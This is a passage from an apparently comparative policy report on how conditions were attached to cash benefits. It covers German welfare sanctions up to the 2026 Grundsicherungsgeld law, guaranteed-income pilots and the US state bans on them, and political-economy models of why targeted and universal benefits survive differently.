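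The ruling left Parliament considerable room to impose heavier sanctions. The judges rejected the heavier cuts "based on current findings", so strong evidence that such sanctions work could justify them in exceptional cases. The judges also allowed the state to stop benefits completely for people who refuse a reasonable job that is really available and would pay enough to live on, provided they first have a chance to explain their personal situation. Such people could secure the minimum themselves, and the state owes it only to those who cannot.

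The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ruled only on sanctions against recipients aged 25 and over. The labour ministry, BMAS (2019), told job centres that the judgment did not cover sanctions for missed appointments, which were by far the most common kind. The judges set no deadline for a new law, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, but job centres had to lift cuts above 30% that recipients could still appeal.

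### Bürgergeld and the return of full stops

Parliament suspended most sanctions for the second half of 2022. In January 2023 a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats replaced Hartz IV with Bürgergeld, or citizens' benefit. The basic rate rose from €449 to €502. A first breach now cut the benefit by 10% for one month, a second by 20% for two months and any further one by 30% for three. Recipients could keep savings of up to €40,000 in their first year, and job centres no longer had to put quick job placement ahead of training. Despite its name, Bürgergeld still had an income test and a work condition. The government had also wanted a six-month period almost without sanctions, but Christian Democrats in the upper house forced it to drop the idea.

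Germany brought back full withdrawal of the basic rate after just over a year. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down a €60 billion transfer in the federal budget, and the coalition needed savings. From March 2024, people who refused a job within a year of an earlier sanction could lose the whole basic rate for up to two months, although the state kept paying their rent. The government expected to save about €170 million a year. The rule relied on an exception that the court had left open in its earlier ruling on sanctions. Parliament limited the rule to two years, and job centres rarely applied it.

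By then Bürgergeld was unpopular. In a poll cited by OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, 68% of Germans agreed with the Christian Democrats that the scheme gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for work. A related criticism is that the income test takes back most of what recipients earn. Someone whose monthly pay rises from €600 to €700 keeps €30 of the extra €100. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor, campaigned in 2025 on abolishing Bürgergeld and said this would save several billion euros.

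### What German studies find

Whether sanctions work depends partly on what counts as success. The economists Gerard van den Berg, Arne Uhlendorff and Joachim Wolff used official records to study young men in western Germany, who faced the strictest rules. They compared men who had been sanctioned with similar men who had not yet been. The sanctioned men found jobs faster, especially after losing the whole basic rate. But the jobs paid less, and more of the sanctioned men left the labour market.

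Markus Wolf at the Institute for Employment Research, the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, later found similar effects over a longer period. Sanctioned people took work sooner, but their jobs tended to be worse, and the difference in quality lasted for years. A likely reason is that someone who has just lost a third of their food money has to take the first offer.

The threat of a sanction can also affect people who never receive one. Enzo Weber, at the same institute, studied this effect and estimated that the Bürgergeld reform, which eased Germany's rules, reduced the rate at which recipients found jobs by several per cent. The estimate is less certain because the economy was weakening at the time and many refugees from Ukraine were joining the scheme. Still, it supports the judges' assumption that the threat of a cut has some effect.

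People who drop out of contact are the hardest to study. Administrative records show that someone has stopped claiming, but not whether they have moved in with their parents, work off the books or sleep rough. In interviews, people who had received severe sanctions described debts, the threat of losing their homes and growing distrust of the job centre. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they match the judges' concern that stopping payments completely may end cooperation.

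The evidence therefore supports moderate sanctions as a way to get people into a job quickly, but much less as a way to get them into lasting, skilled work. Most of it comes from years when German employers were hiring.

### The law of 2026

Merz became chancellor in 2025 in a coalition with the Social Democrats, who had also been in government for each of the earlier changes. On 5 March 2026 the Bundestag voted by 321 to 268 to replace Bürgergeld with Grundsicherungsgeld ("basic security money"), according to osna.fm's *Bundestag Passes "Grundsicherungsgeld" Reform, Tightening Aid Conditions and Sanctions*. The new benefit began on 1 July. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the final text as *Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* (2026).

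| | Hartz IV, 2007 to 2019 | Bürgergeld, 2023 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breach of a duty | 30% for three months | 10% for one month | 30% for up to three months |
| Third breach in a year | Everything, including rent | 30% for three months | 30% for up to three months |
| Refusing an available job | Same as other breaches | Same as other breaches (whole basic rate possible from March 2024) | Whole basic rate for one to two months |
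| Missed appointment | 10% each | 10% each | 30% from the second one |
| Three missed in a row | Up to 30% | Up to 30% | Whole basic rate, then everything |

A single man who receives the full basic rate of €563 a month plus his rent loses nothing the first time he misses an appointment without a good reason. The second time, he loses €168.90. After a third missed appointment in a row, the job centre classes him as unreachable and, from the next month, pays only his rent. If he goes to the job centre in person during that month, he gets the basic rate for the month, less 30%. If he doesn't, the rent payments stop too, until he appears in person or his approved benefit period ends and he has to apply again.

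The law gives recipients some protections. The job centre should offer a recipient a personal hearing before it decides on a third missed appointment, and should hold one if it knows that the recipient has a mental illness. If a cut would otherwise leave someone with no benefit, they get €1 a month, which keeps their claim and health insurance open. But the law also directs job centres to doubt the sick notes of people who repeatedly use them to excuse missed appointments.

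People disagree about whether the new rules are constitutional. Sanktionsfrei's *Ciao, Bürgergeld!* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against sanctions, calls the reform a calculated breach of the constitution. The rule on refusing work follows the 2019 ruling fairly closely, since it applies only if the job is immediately available and the refusal is deliberate. It is milder in one respect, because the state still covers rent. But the ruling also required that the job pay enough to live on, and the new provision does not mention pay.

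The rule on missed appointments is more vulnerable. Parliament placed it among the conditions for receiving the benefit, outside the paragraphs on sanctions, so the government can argue that an unreachable person does not qualify. But the person's needs are the same whether the rule is a condition or a sanction, and the 2019 judges found no evidence that taking away everything makes people cooperate. In the rule's favour, the man in the example can restore his benefit by turning up, and the judges considered it essential that people have such a way to restore it.

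Other changes tighten the work condition. People must take full-time work if they need it to get off the benefit and can reasonably do it. Job placement again takes priority over training, with exceptions mainly for people under 30. Parents can now be required to work once their youngest child is 14 months old, if childcare is available. Previously, they were exempt until the child turned three. The savings that people can keep while claiming fell to between €5,000 for those under 30 and €20,000 for those aged 50 or over, and the first-year grace period ended.

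*Änderungen im SGB II*, Landkreis Leipzig's summary of the reform, confirms that the basic rate did not change. It has been €563 since January 2024, so inflation has reduced its value while Parliament argued about sanctions. The law also did not change the rule that lets recipients keep only €30 of an extra €100 they earn, although this was one of the main complaints about work incentives.

The reform is expected to save far less than the campaign promised. The government's bill lists it among several measures that should reduce spending from 2026, along with a higher minimum wage and moving Ukrainian refugees to another benefit. An opposition amendment in the Bundestag put the reform's savings at €136 million for 2026 to 2029. Its sponsors wanted harsher rules and cited the figure to argue that the law was too weak. That is €34 million a year, or about €6 for each of the 5.5 million people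 on the benefit.

Larger savings would require many more people to leave the benefit for work. About 300,000 single adults would have to leave to save €2 billion a year in basic rates alone, or fewer if savings on their rent are included. Sanctions cannot save billions by themselves, because they affect few people and last only months.

### Basic income and the same government

In March 2026, the month Parliament voted to tighten the benefit, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, a Christian Democrat, said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. He added that people need a purposeful activity, osna.fm reported. By October he had dropped the phrase "unconditional basic income" because of its negative associations, but said he would still examine the concept closely, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept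 weiter prüfen* (2026). He wants to tax the sales of AI businesses and spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

When a journalist asked Merz on 2 November whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs, he said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages. But he added that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years (Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026)). His answer was more cautious than some accounts suggest, including the paraphrase in Mureithi. It was still news in Germany, because his party usually rejects the idea.

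Eight days later Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, said that AI could remove about 800,000 German jobs, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nahles* (2026). She expects this to take 15 years and a similar number of new jobs to appear. If she is right, the government's two positions are compatible, because most people will have work and the government can discuss basic income without introducing it. Neither Merz nor Wildberger proposed a bill, an amount or a date.

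If far more jobs disappear, some of the new sanctions will weaken more than others. A job centre can stop the basic rate for refusing work only if there is a real job to refuse, so that penalty would become rare without any change in the law, unlike the American food stamp limit. But however few vacancies there were, job centres could still cut payments by 30% for people who fail to document enough applications, and stop all payments to those who miss three appointments. The rule that puts placement ahead of training would make little sense for someone whose whole occupation had disappeared.

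In their 2019 ruling, the judges allowed work duties because they help people out of need, mainly through paid employment, and required them to be suitable for that aim. If automation left hardly any jobs, a duty to keep applying would be difficult to defend on those terms, and recipients could challenge it. A German court could then strike down the work condition while leaving the payment in place, but only after someone had lost money and sued.

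## Guaranteed-income pilots and the laws that ban them

German lawmakers defend sanctions partly because they expect people with a secure income to put less effort into finding work. Researchers have tested this by giving people regular payments with no conditions. Recipients worked slightly less in the most reliable American trial but showed no clear change in most other trials. Several American states banned their cities and counties from making such payments before this evidence was available.

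### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran its trial in Illinois and Texas with funding from donors including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. The $1,000 payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

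Recipients' labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower than the control group's. They worked one to two hours a week less, a fall of roughly 5%, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Each extra dollar a household received reduced its other income by 29 cents. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so the average household lost about $3,300 in other income and ended up about $8,100 better off.

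The researchers asked detailed questions about pay and working conditions and could rule out even small improvements in recipients' jobs. Supporters of unconditional cash had hoped it would let people hold out for better ones. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the time they spent on childcare or looking for work hardly changed. They felt better in the first year, but not in the second and third. The loss of earned income grew as the trial went on.

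These findings deserve more weight than those of other American pilots because 96% of participants answered the final survey and the researchers also had employers' wage records. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse for employment research, gives the design its high rating. The trial supports the claim that cash without a work condition reduces work, though recipients kept most of the money as extra income.

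### Stockton and the other American pilots

The pilot in Stockton, California, suggested the opposite. From February 2019 it paid 125 residents of poorer neighbourhoods $500 a month for two years. Stacia West, Amy Castro Baker and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in the control group. Cash may have helped people pay for transport or take time off to attend interviews. But the seven-point difference between the two groups' gains amounts to about nine recipients, and the pandemic disrupted the second year.

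Cities copied Stockton, often with federal pandemic relief money. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, those 30 raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

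Chance explains much of that range. Half of these trials had 151 recipients or fewer. If about half of all participants have a job, a trial with 151 recipients and 175 controls can show a gap of 11 percentage points in either direction even when the money has no effect. Trials also lost participants. Among those that reported dropout, an average of 37% of participants were missing by the end, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who did not.

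The four trials with at least 500 recipients reduced employment by an average of 3.2 percentage points. One of them, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its sample, and another, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, found no significant effect. But Corinth and Mayhew point out that the average is close to what earlier research on income and work would predict.

Advocates interpret the same pilots differently. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reviews more than 40 of them in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The review includes recipients' own accounts and studies without random assignment. Full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes, but that figure needs a control group, because in Stockton full-time work also rose among people who received no payments.

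### Finland, Germany and Kenya

Finland's experiment came closest to testing what happens when a government removes conditions from an existing benefit. In 2017 and 2018, the state paid €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, to 2,000 people chosen at random from those receiving that benefit. They no longer had to look for work to receive the money, and they kept it if they found a job. Other people on the benefit served as the control group.

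In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found no significant difference in days worked between recipients and the control group during the first year. In the second year, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the control group. But in January 2018 the government introduced a rule, the activation model, that cut unemployment benefit by 4.65% for people who did not work, train or use job services enough over about three months. The rule affected more of the control group than of the recipients, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the basic income.

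The first-year result is easier to interpret. Employment did not change when recipients no longer had to search for jobs and could keep the money if they worked, though the two changes may have cancelled each other out. Some recipients also still claimed extra unemployment benefit, for example for their children, and had to follow the usual rules to get it.

In a German trial, the association Mein Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years to 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone. That was more than twice the basic rate that German job centres pay. Researchers at the economic institute DIW Berlin reported in April 2025 that recipients worked about 40 hours a week, much like the control group. Most recipients already had jobs when the trial started, so the results provide little evidence about the unemployed people whom sanctions target.

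The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month. It promised 44 villages 12 years of payments, 80 villages two years, and 71 villages a single sum of about $500 a person. Another 100 villages are the control group. *Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports that over roughly the first two years people did not work less overall, but many left wage labour to run small businesses. These businesses grew most where people had the lump sum or the 12-year promise. Poor Kenyan villagers often lack the money to start a business, so the result may not apply to rich countries.

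The table shows the effects on work. The results for Baby's First Years, a trial with low-income mothers in four American cities, come from Vivalt and colleagues' comparison with other programmes.

| Trial | Payment per month | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | $1,000 for three years | 1,000 | Participation down 3.9 points, one to two fewer hours a week |
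| Stockton | $500 for two years | 125 | Full-time work up 12 points in the first year, against 5 in the control group |
| Chelsea | $400 for nine months | 1,067 | No significant change |
| Baby's First Years | $333 for about six years | 400 | No change found |
| Average of 30 American trials | About $600 | 359 on average | Employment up 0.8 points (down 3.2 in the four largest) |
| Finland | €560 for two years | 2,000 | No change in the first year, six more days in the second |
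| Germany | €1,200 for three years | 122 | No clear change |
| Kenya | About $22.50 for two or 12 years, or a lump sum | About 23,000 | No overall change, with a move from wages to self-employment |

### What a pilot cannot show

As in the experiments of the 1970s, almost all recipients knew the money would stop, so a permanent payment might lead more people to leave work. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, which found that earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, more than in the OpenResearch trial. Lottery winners often have higher incomes than people in pilots, so the comparison is rough.

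If people respond mainly to their current income, a three-year trial is a better guide to a permanent payment than standard economic theory implies. In that theory, people spread a temporary gain over their whole lives, so $36,000 over three years should barely change how much they work. OpenResearch's participants instead used nearly all the money each month, either to spend more or to work less.

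Pilots also leave wages and prices almost unchanged, because 1,000 recipients across two large states are too few to affect them. If every adult received $1,000 a month, employers might have to raise pay to fill unpleasant jobs, and landlords in areas short of housing could charge more. Taxes would probably have to rise as well, because paying about 265 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3.2 trillion. Pilot recipients did not have to pay for the cash they received. Kenya's trial can measure some effects on local markets because it pays whole villages, but its money comes from abroad.

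Timing is another problem for the American evidence. None of the 30 trials ended before the pandemic, and many overlapped with stimulus cheques, larger unemployment benefits or the monthly child payments of 2021. Pilots also usually secure their funding in advance, so recipients don't depend on a legislature to renew it each year.

### Five states ban the payments

Opponents of guaranteed income turned to state legislatures, which can overrule cities and counties. According to the Local Solutions Support Center's *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026), five states had bans in late March 2026, and legislators in Illinois, North Carolina and Wisconsin were considering them.

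| State | Became law | Who may not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2023 | State agencies and local governments |
| South Dakota | March 2024 | Counties, townships and municipalities |
| Idaho | March 2024 | Local governments, unless a state law authorises it |
| Iowa | May 2024 | Counties and cities, unless recipients must work or train |
| Kansas | April 2025 | Counties and cities using tax revenue, unless the legislature approves |

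The South Dakota House passed its ban by 64 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The Iowa House was more divided, voting 55–43 for its ban, with seven Republicans joining all the Democrats against, as McCullough (2024) reported in The Gazette. The state Senate then passed the bill 35–13 (Plural Policy, *HF 2319*, 2024).

Supporters of the bans talked mostly about work. The stated purpose of the Arkansas General Assembly's *Work Protection Act* (2023) is "to promote the value of work". Steven Holt, who sponsored Iowa's bill, said the state would not let local governments "murder our work ethic", according to Little Village's *House Republicans vote to end UBI study early*. He also predicted more dependency and poverty. In Kansas, the Democratic governor, Laura Kelly, gave a different reason. She wrote in *Messages from the Governor* (2025) that she favoured local control but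 feared such programmes would push up property taxes, so she let the bill become law without signing it.

Iowa's law shows most clearly that legislators objected to the lack of conditions. The Iowa Legislature's *County and City Guaranteed Income Programs* (2024) bans regular cash payments that are "unearned" and usable for any purpose, but exempts programmes that require work or training. An Iowa city may pay a poor resident $500 a month for attending a course, but not unconditionally. Bettencourt's *S.B. No. 2010*, a Texas bill, included a similar exemption that also covered job search.

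The evidence on work cannot have persuaded most of these legislators, because four of the five bans became law before the OpenResearch team published its trial results in July 2024. The Foundation for Government Accountability (FGA), a conservative think tank that promotes the bans, now relies heavily on that trial. FGA's *Guaranteed Failure* concludes that in every category, payments either had no effect or harmed recipients. That goes too far, since the trial's recipients were able to spend more and reported higher well-being in the first year.

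Some of the bans affected few, if any, existing programmes. Reynold Nesiba, a Democratic senator in South Dakota who wanted guaranteed jobs instead, told Keene (2024) that he had not heard of any town in the state planning a guaranteed-income programme. Lawrence Journal-World's *Bill stopping cities, counties from using money to create guaranteed income programs* describes a Kansas county that had proposed payments to low-income single mothers but not started them. Iowa did have a pilot running, which paid 110 people, and the state's ban ended local governments' part in it four months early.

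Democratic governors vetoed bans in Arizona and Wisconsin (Michigan Public, *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty*, 2024). Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, objected that the bill's broad wording could threaten other programmes that residents relied on (Route Fifty, *States take aim at local basic income programs*, 2024). In February 2026, Kansas legislators introduced a bill to repeal their state's ban, but its last recorded action is referral to a committee (FastDemocracy, *SB 468*, 2026).

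### Harris County, Texas

Texas has no ban, but a state lawsuit stopped its largest planned programme. Harris County, which includes Houston, intended to use federal funds to give 1,928 poor residents $500 a month for 18 months. It would have chosen them by lottery from about 55,000 eligible applicants. In 2024 Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, sued, arguing that the Texas constitution forbids gifts of public money to individuals.

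Two lower courts refused to halt Harris County's payments, but the Texas Supreme Court halted them in June 2024, without deciding whether the programme was legal. In *In re State*, Blacklock (2024) wrote for the court that a Texas government must keep control over public money after paying it out, so that it serves a public purpose. The county did not plan to check what people bought, and he contrasted this with food stamps and housing vouchers, which recipients can use only for their intended purpose. The court was also sceptical of the county's argument that the extra spending would develop the local economy.

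The county responded by adding conditions, putting the money on a debit card that worked only for categories such as housing, groceries and medical care (Harris County Attorney's Office, *Harris County secures legal win over Community Prosperity Program*). A trial judge allowed this version in October 2024, but a higher court blocked it during the appeal (Texas Policy Research, *Texas Court Temporarily Halts Harris County Guaranteed Income Program*). County commissioners abandoned the program in 2025, voting 3–1 to spend the money on services such as rental assistance (Defender Network, *Harris County guaranteed income program ended*).

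The Fifteenth Court of Appeals then set aside the trial judge's rulings and dismissed the case at the request of both sides (*State of Texas v. Harris County, Texas*, 2025). Texas therefore has no final ruling on whether a county may pay people cash without conditions. The suit still stopped the programme, because the county could not pay anyone while the case was pending. The Texas constitution also restricts gifts of money by the state itself, so a cash payment from the Texas legislature could face the same objection, though a federal payment would not.

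The Texas Senate voted 22–9 in April 2025 to pass Sen. Paul Bettencourt's bill banning guaranteed-income programmes (Office of Sen. Paul Bettencourt's *Texas Senate Passes Sen. Bettencourt's Bill to Stop "Lottery Socialism"* (2025)). The bill died in the House along with three similar ones, according to KERA News' *Bills banning guaranteed income programs fail at Texas legislature* (2025). Austin was able to finish a programme that paid 97 people $1,000 a month for a year.

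### Ontario

Ontario's pilot ended although no ban or lawsuit stopped it. In 2017 the province's Liberal government began paying about 4,000 low-income people in and around Hamilton, Thunder Bay and Lindsay. A single person could get up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of any earnings, so someone who earned C$10,000 received C$11,989. The province promised three years of payments and did not require recipients to work.

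Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won the June 2018 election after indicating that they would let the pilot finish, but they cancelled the pilot at the end of July. The responsible minister, Lisa MacLeod, said it was expensive and did not help people become independent. The last payments went out in March 2019, and the government never completed its evaluation. Researchers at McMaster University later surveyed 217 former recipients and found that most of those who had worked before the pilot kept working during it. This is weak evidence because the researchers had no control group and the respondents were volunteers.

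The cabinet could cancel the payments without a legislative vote, much as Alaska's governor halved the dividend with a veto. Some recipients had already started courses or signed leases because they expected three years of income.

### Pilots that became permanent

Ireland has gone furthest in making a pilot permanent. From 2022 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Recipients spent more hours on their art and fewer on other jobs. In 2026 the government began a permanent successor with the same payment and number of places, though each artist receives the money for only three years.

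The Irish payment has no income test, but applicants have to prove that they are practising artists. This limits the payment to one group and comes close to a work condition, since those artists already work in a badly paid field. The scheme's success is therefore weak evidence that voters would accept the same payment for everyone.

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, budgeted $7.5 million for 2026 to continue a guaranteed income after a two-year pilot that paid 3,250 households $500 a month. At that rate, the new money would cover at most 1,250 households for a year, and the county must renew the funding each year. Advocates also want state programmes, and *Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level* (2026), by Legislators for Guaranteed Income, counts more than 20 such bills in 11 US states.

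The programme in Flint, Michigan, is closer to a universal payment, although each family receives it only for a short time. According to FGA, every pregnant woman there, whatever her income, receives $1,500, then $500 a month for the baby's first year. Part of the money comes from the TANF block grant.

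## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only two of the eight cases, American cash welfare and food stamps with Medicaid, include a payment that began without a work condition and later gained one. Extra paperwork and losses of value each occurred in six cases.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Why people receive it | Legal form | What changed, and who acted | How long the original terms lasted |
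|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | A share of oil wealth | Yearly appropriation | A governor, then the legislature, paid less than the formula | 1983 to 2015 |
| American cash welfare | Need | Entitlement until 1996, then a fixed grant to states | Congress added work rules; states redirected money; prices rose | 32 years until the first federal work rule |
| Food stamps and Medicaid | Need | Entitlements | Congress added work rules; states tightened checks | Food stamps: until the 1970s (weak rule) and 1996 (strict rule). Medicaid expansion: 15 years |
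| American tax credits | Work and children | Tax expenditures | Congress lifted one earnings rule, then let it return | One year |
| Child benefits and pensions in Canada and Britain | Children or old age | Entitlements | Governments added income tests and let prices erode most amounts | Without an income test: family allowance 1947 to 1989, Canadian pension 1952 to 1989, British Child Benefit until 2013, Winter Fuel Payment 1997 to 2024 |
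| Iran's cash payment | Compensation for dearer fuel | Government scheme with no guaranteed value | Prices rose; governments later excluded richer people and limited spending | Half the value went in three years |
| Germany's minimum income | Need | Entitlement with constitutional backing | A court struck down the heaviest sanctions; Parliament eased the rest, then tightened them | Work condition from the start |
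| Guaranteed-income pilots | Research and relief | Temporary budgets or gifts | States banned new ones; a cabinet and a lawsuit stopped others | Usually one to three years, by design |

The next table counts each change once per case, even if it happened several times or affected only one programme.

| Change | Added later | There from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Work condition | 2: cash welfare; food stamps and Medicaid | 2: tax credits; Germany |
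| Income test | 2: Canada and Britain; Iran | 5: cash welfare; food stamps and Medicaid; tax credits; Germany; most pilots |
| Spending limit | 2: Iran; Harris County's planned payments | 1: food stamps and Medicaid |
| More paperwork | 6: all except Alaska and the pilots | – |
| Lost value | 6: all except food stamps and Medicaid, and the pilots | – |

The tax credits appear in the last row because the Child Tax Credit's maximum stayed at $2,000 from 2018 to 2024, apart from the 2021 expansion, while prices rose, though the EITC kept its value.

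Payments that went to everyone usually lost value before governments restricted them. Canada's family allowance, Britain's Child Benefit and Iran's cash payment all shrank in real terms before governments took money from richer recipients. Only after that did Iran limit what people could buy with the payment. In the United States, Congress imposed the work rule on poor adults first, and most of the paperwork and loss of value followed. Germany moved in both directions, easing its sanctions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and toughening them in 2024 and 2026.

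### Programmes that point the other way

These eight cases are not a random sample. Several are well known because their terms changed, which makes change look more common than it is, and half of the eight are purely American. The counts therefore cannot show how often governments in general add conditions.

Old-age pensions that rise automatically with prices are the clearest contrasting cases. American Social Security is adjusted every year and has no income test, but it requires a record of past work. A 1983 law still raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, which cut the monthly benefit of people born in 1960 or later by up to 14%, according to Greenstein (2022), *Targeting, Universalism, and Other Factors Affecting Social Programs' Political Strength*. SSI, the federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, has also risen with prices, and Congress has never cut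 the benefit.

Some programmes became easier to claim. Medicaid mostly covered people on cash welfare until the mid-1980s, when Congress opened it to many more children and pregnant women. Most states also relaxed or dropped asset tests for food stamps, and by 2022 only South Carolina still had a lifetime food stamp ban for people with drug felonies. The 2025 law reversed part of this trend, but both programmes grew greatly over forty years.

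### How targeting can shrink a budget

Many economists explain a programme's fate by who gains from it. If a government has a fixed sum to give away, it helps poor people most by paying nobody else. Gelbach and Pritchett (1997), in *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor*, dropped the assumption that the sum is fixed. In their model, a policymaker first decides how much of the budget to target at poor people, and voters then choose the tax rate. Poor voters want a high rate and rich voters a low one, so middle earners decide the outcome. Middle earners want some benefits because they might lose their jobs or because they care about poor people.

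An invented society of 100 people shows how this works. Thirty people never have earnings, 60 earn $50,000 when they have work, and ten earn $100,000. Each middle earner has a one-in-ten chance of being out of work, so six of them have no earnings at any time. Total earnings are $3.7 million, and everyone pays the same tax rate, t. Assume that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a person at any income. Middle earners then choose the tax rate that makes this sum as large as possible:

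0.1 × ln(benefit) + 0.9 × ln(income in work)

1. Suppose the benefit goes only to the 36 people without earnings. A middle earner in work keeps $50,000 × (1 − t) and prefers a tax of 10%. It raises $370,000, or about $10,280 for each recipient.
2. Suppose the benefit goes to everyone. A middle earner in work now pays $50,000 × t and gets $37,000 × t back, so each percentage point of tax costs $130 instead of $500. The preferred tax is 38.5%, which raises about $1.42 million, or $14,230 for each person.

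The poor get almost $4,000 more from the universal payment than from the targeted one. Middle earners with jobs end up with $45,000 either way, so the extra money comes from the rich. A policymaker who expected the tax to stay at 10% would have chosen targeting, because $370,000 shared among 100 people is only $3,700 each.

If the benefit went only to the 30 people who never work, a selfish middle earner could never receive it and so would vote for no tax. Moene and Wallerstein (2001) reached this result in *Targeting and political support for welfare spending*, using a similar model in which a majority may abolish a narrowly targeted benefit even though it costs almost nothing. Their earlier paper, *Political Support for Targeted versus Universalistic Welfare Policies*, showed that the gap between targeted and universal benefits narrows if voters care somewhat about others.

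The example also assumes that people work just as much under a 38.5% tax as under a 10% tax. If they worked less, the universal payment would lose part of its advantage.

American cash welfare fits these models well. It went only to the very poor, and most voters could not expect to need it. SSI does not fit, because it is also narrow but has kept its value. The Canada Child Benefit is another exception, because it pays the richest families nothing but pays poor families far more than the universal allowance did.

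A second model helps explain why the EITC grew while cash welfare shrank. Moene and Wallerstein's *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* separates benefits for people in work from benefits for people without earnings. If the typical worker's pay falls behind the average, that worker gains more from redistribution among the employed but is less willing to pay for insurance against losing a job. Greater inequality therefore raises support for benefits for people in work and lowers support for benefits for people without earnings. Spending data for 18 rich countries from 1980 to 1995 support the main predictions, including that benefits for people without earnings are smaller where pay is more unequal.

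### The paradox of redistribution

In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made a similar argument about whole countries. They argued that the more a country targets its benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality. In their account, middle earners who receive benefits side with the working class to defend them, but if benefits go only to the poor, middle earners side with the rich to keep spending down. They compared 11 rich democracies, mostly with data from 1985, and found that countries with broader systems spent more and had less poverty.

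The pattern weakened when researchers repeated the test. Marx et al. (2016) cite work by Lane Kenworthy showing that the link faded over the 1990s and 2000s. *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"* (Gugushvili and Laenen, 2021), a review of this research, reports that it had vanished by 2005. Marx and his colleagues extended the test to 25 countries and found either no link or a slight one in the opposite direction. One reason may be that governments had begun to pay targeted benefits to low-paid workers, who attract more sympathy than people without jobs.

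Universal systems still tend to spend more, and countries that spend more have less poverty. But the review found almost no evidence for the class alliances that were supposed to produce this result. Classes disagree about welfare to a similar extent in countries with very different systems. Busemeyer and Iversen (2020) add that the spread of private alternatives changes how targeting affects public support.

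A more direct test supports half of the argument. Laenen, Roosma and Achterberg (2025), in *It's the middle that matters?*, used a European survey from 2016 and 2017 that asked about two radical reforms. Middle earners sided with high earners in opposing a welfare state only for the poor, but income groups differed much less over a universal basic income. The survey asked about hypothetical reforms, so it shows little about how voters would react to a tax bill.

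The evidence that universal payments survive better than targeted ones is weak, and survival is a separate question from how much they redistribute. Gugushvili and Laenen report that Kenworthy found no link between targeting and later changes in redistribution. In a study of 18 countries from 1990 to 2002, Kenneth Nelson found that social insurance held up slightly better than means-tested aid, but both fell relative to wages. Paul Pierson, however, had pointed out that a universal programme's size makes it an obvious target for a government looking for savings.

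This is roughly what happened in Canada and Britain, where governments took child benefits from richer parents because paying everyone was expensive. American unemployment insurance covers workers at all income levels, yet the share of unemployed people receiving it fell from 41% in 1979 to 28% in 2019, according to Greenstein. He concludes that a programme can be politically strong without including everyone, and that reaching well above the poverty line helps. The EITC fits this conclusion. So did Medicaid in 2017, when its broad reach helped to defeat an attempt to cut it, but in 2025 Congress gave it a work requirement.

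### Who seems to deserve help

Voters also care about who the recipients are. Research on deservingness, much of it building on work by the sociologist Wim van Oorschot, finds that people judge recipients by five criteria. They are more willing to help someone who is in real need, is not to blame for it, has contributed or is trying to, is grateful, and seems similar to themselves.

Pensioners do well on most of these criteria, while single mothers without jobs often do badly. Greenstein cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that racial prejudice and stereotypes about Black mothers did much to make cash welfare unpopular. Surveys also show that Americans are more generous with food or medical care than with cash. Support for the Child Tax Credit falls by 14 to 18 percentage points when interviewers describe it as cash for families instead of a tax credit.

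Beliefs about who deserves help explain the work rules better than the voting models do. Congress applied its strictest food stamp work rule to adults without children, the group for whom Greenstein finds the least political support. It suspended the rule in 2009 and 2020, when most people could see that the unemployed were not to blame, and brought it back once jobs returned. The bans on American income pilots also fit this explanation, since Iowa's exempts programmes that require work or training.

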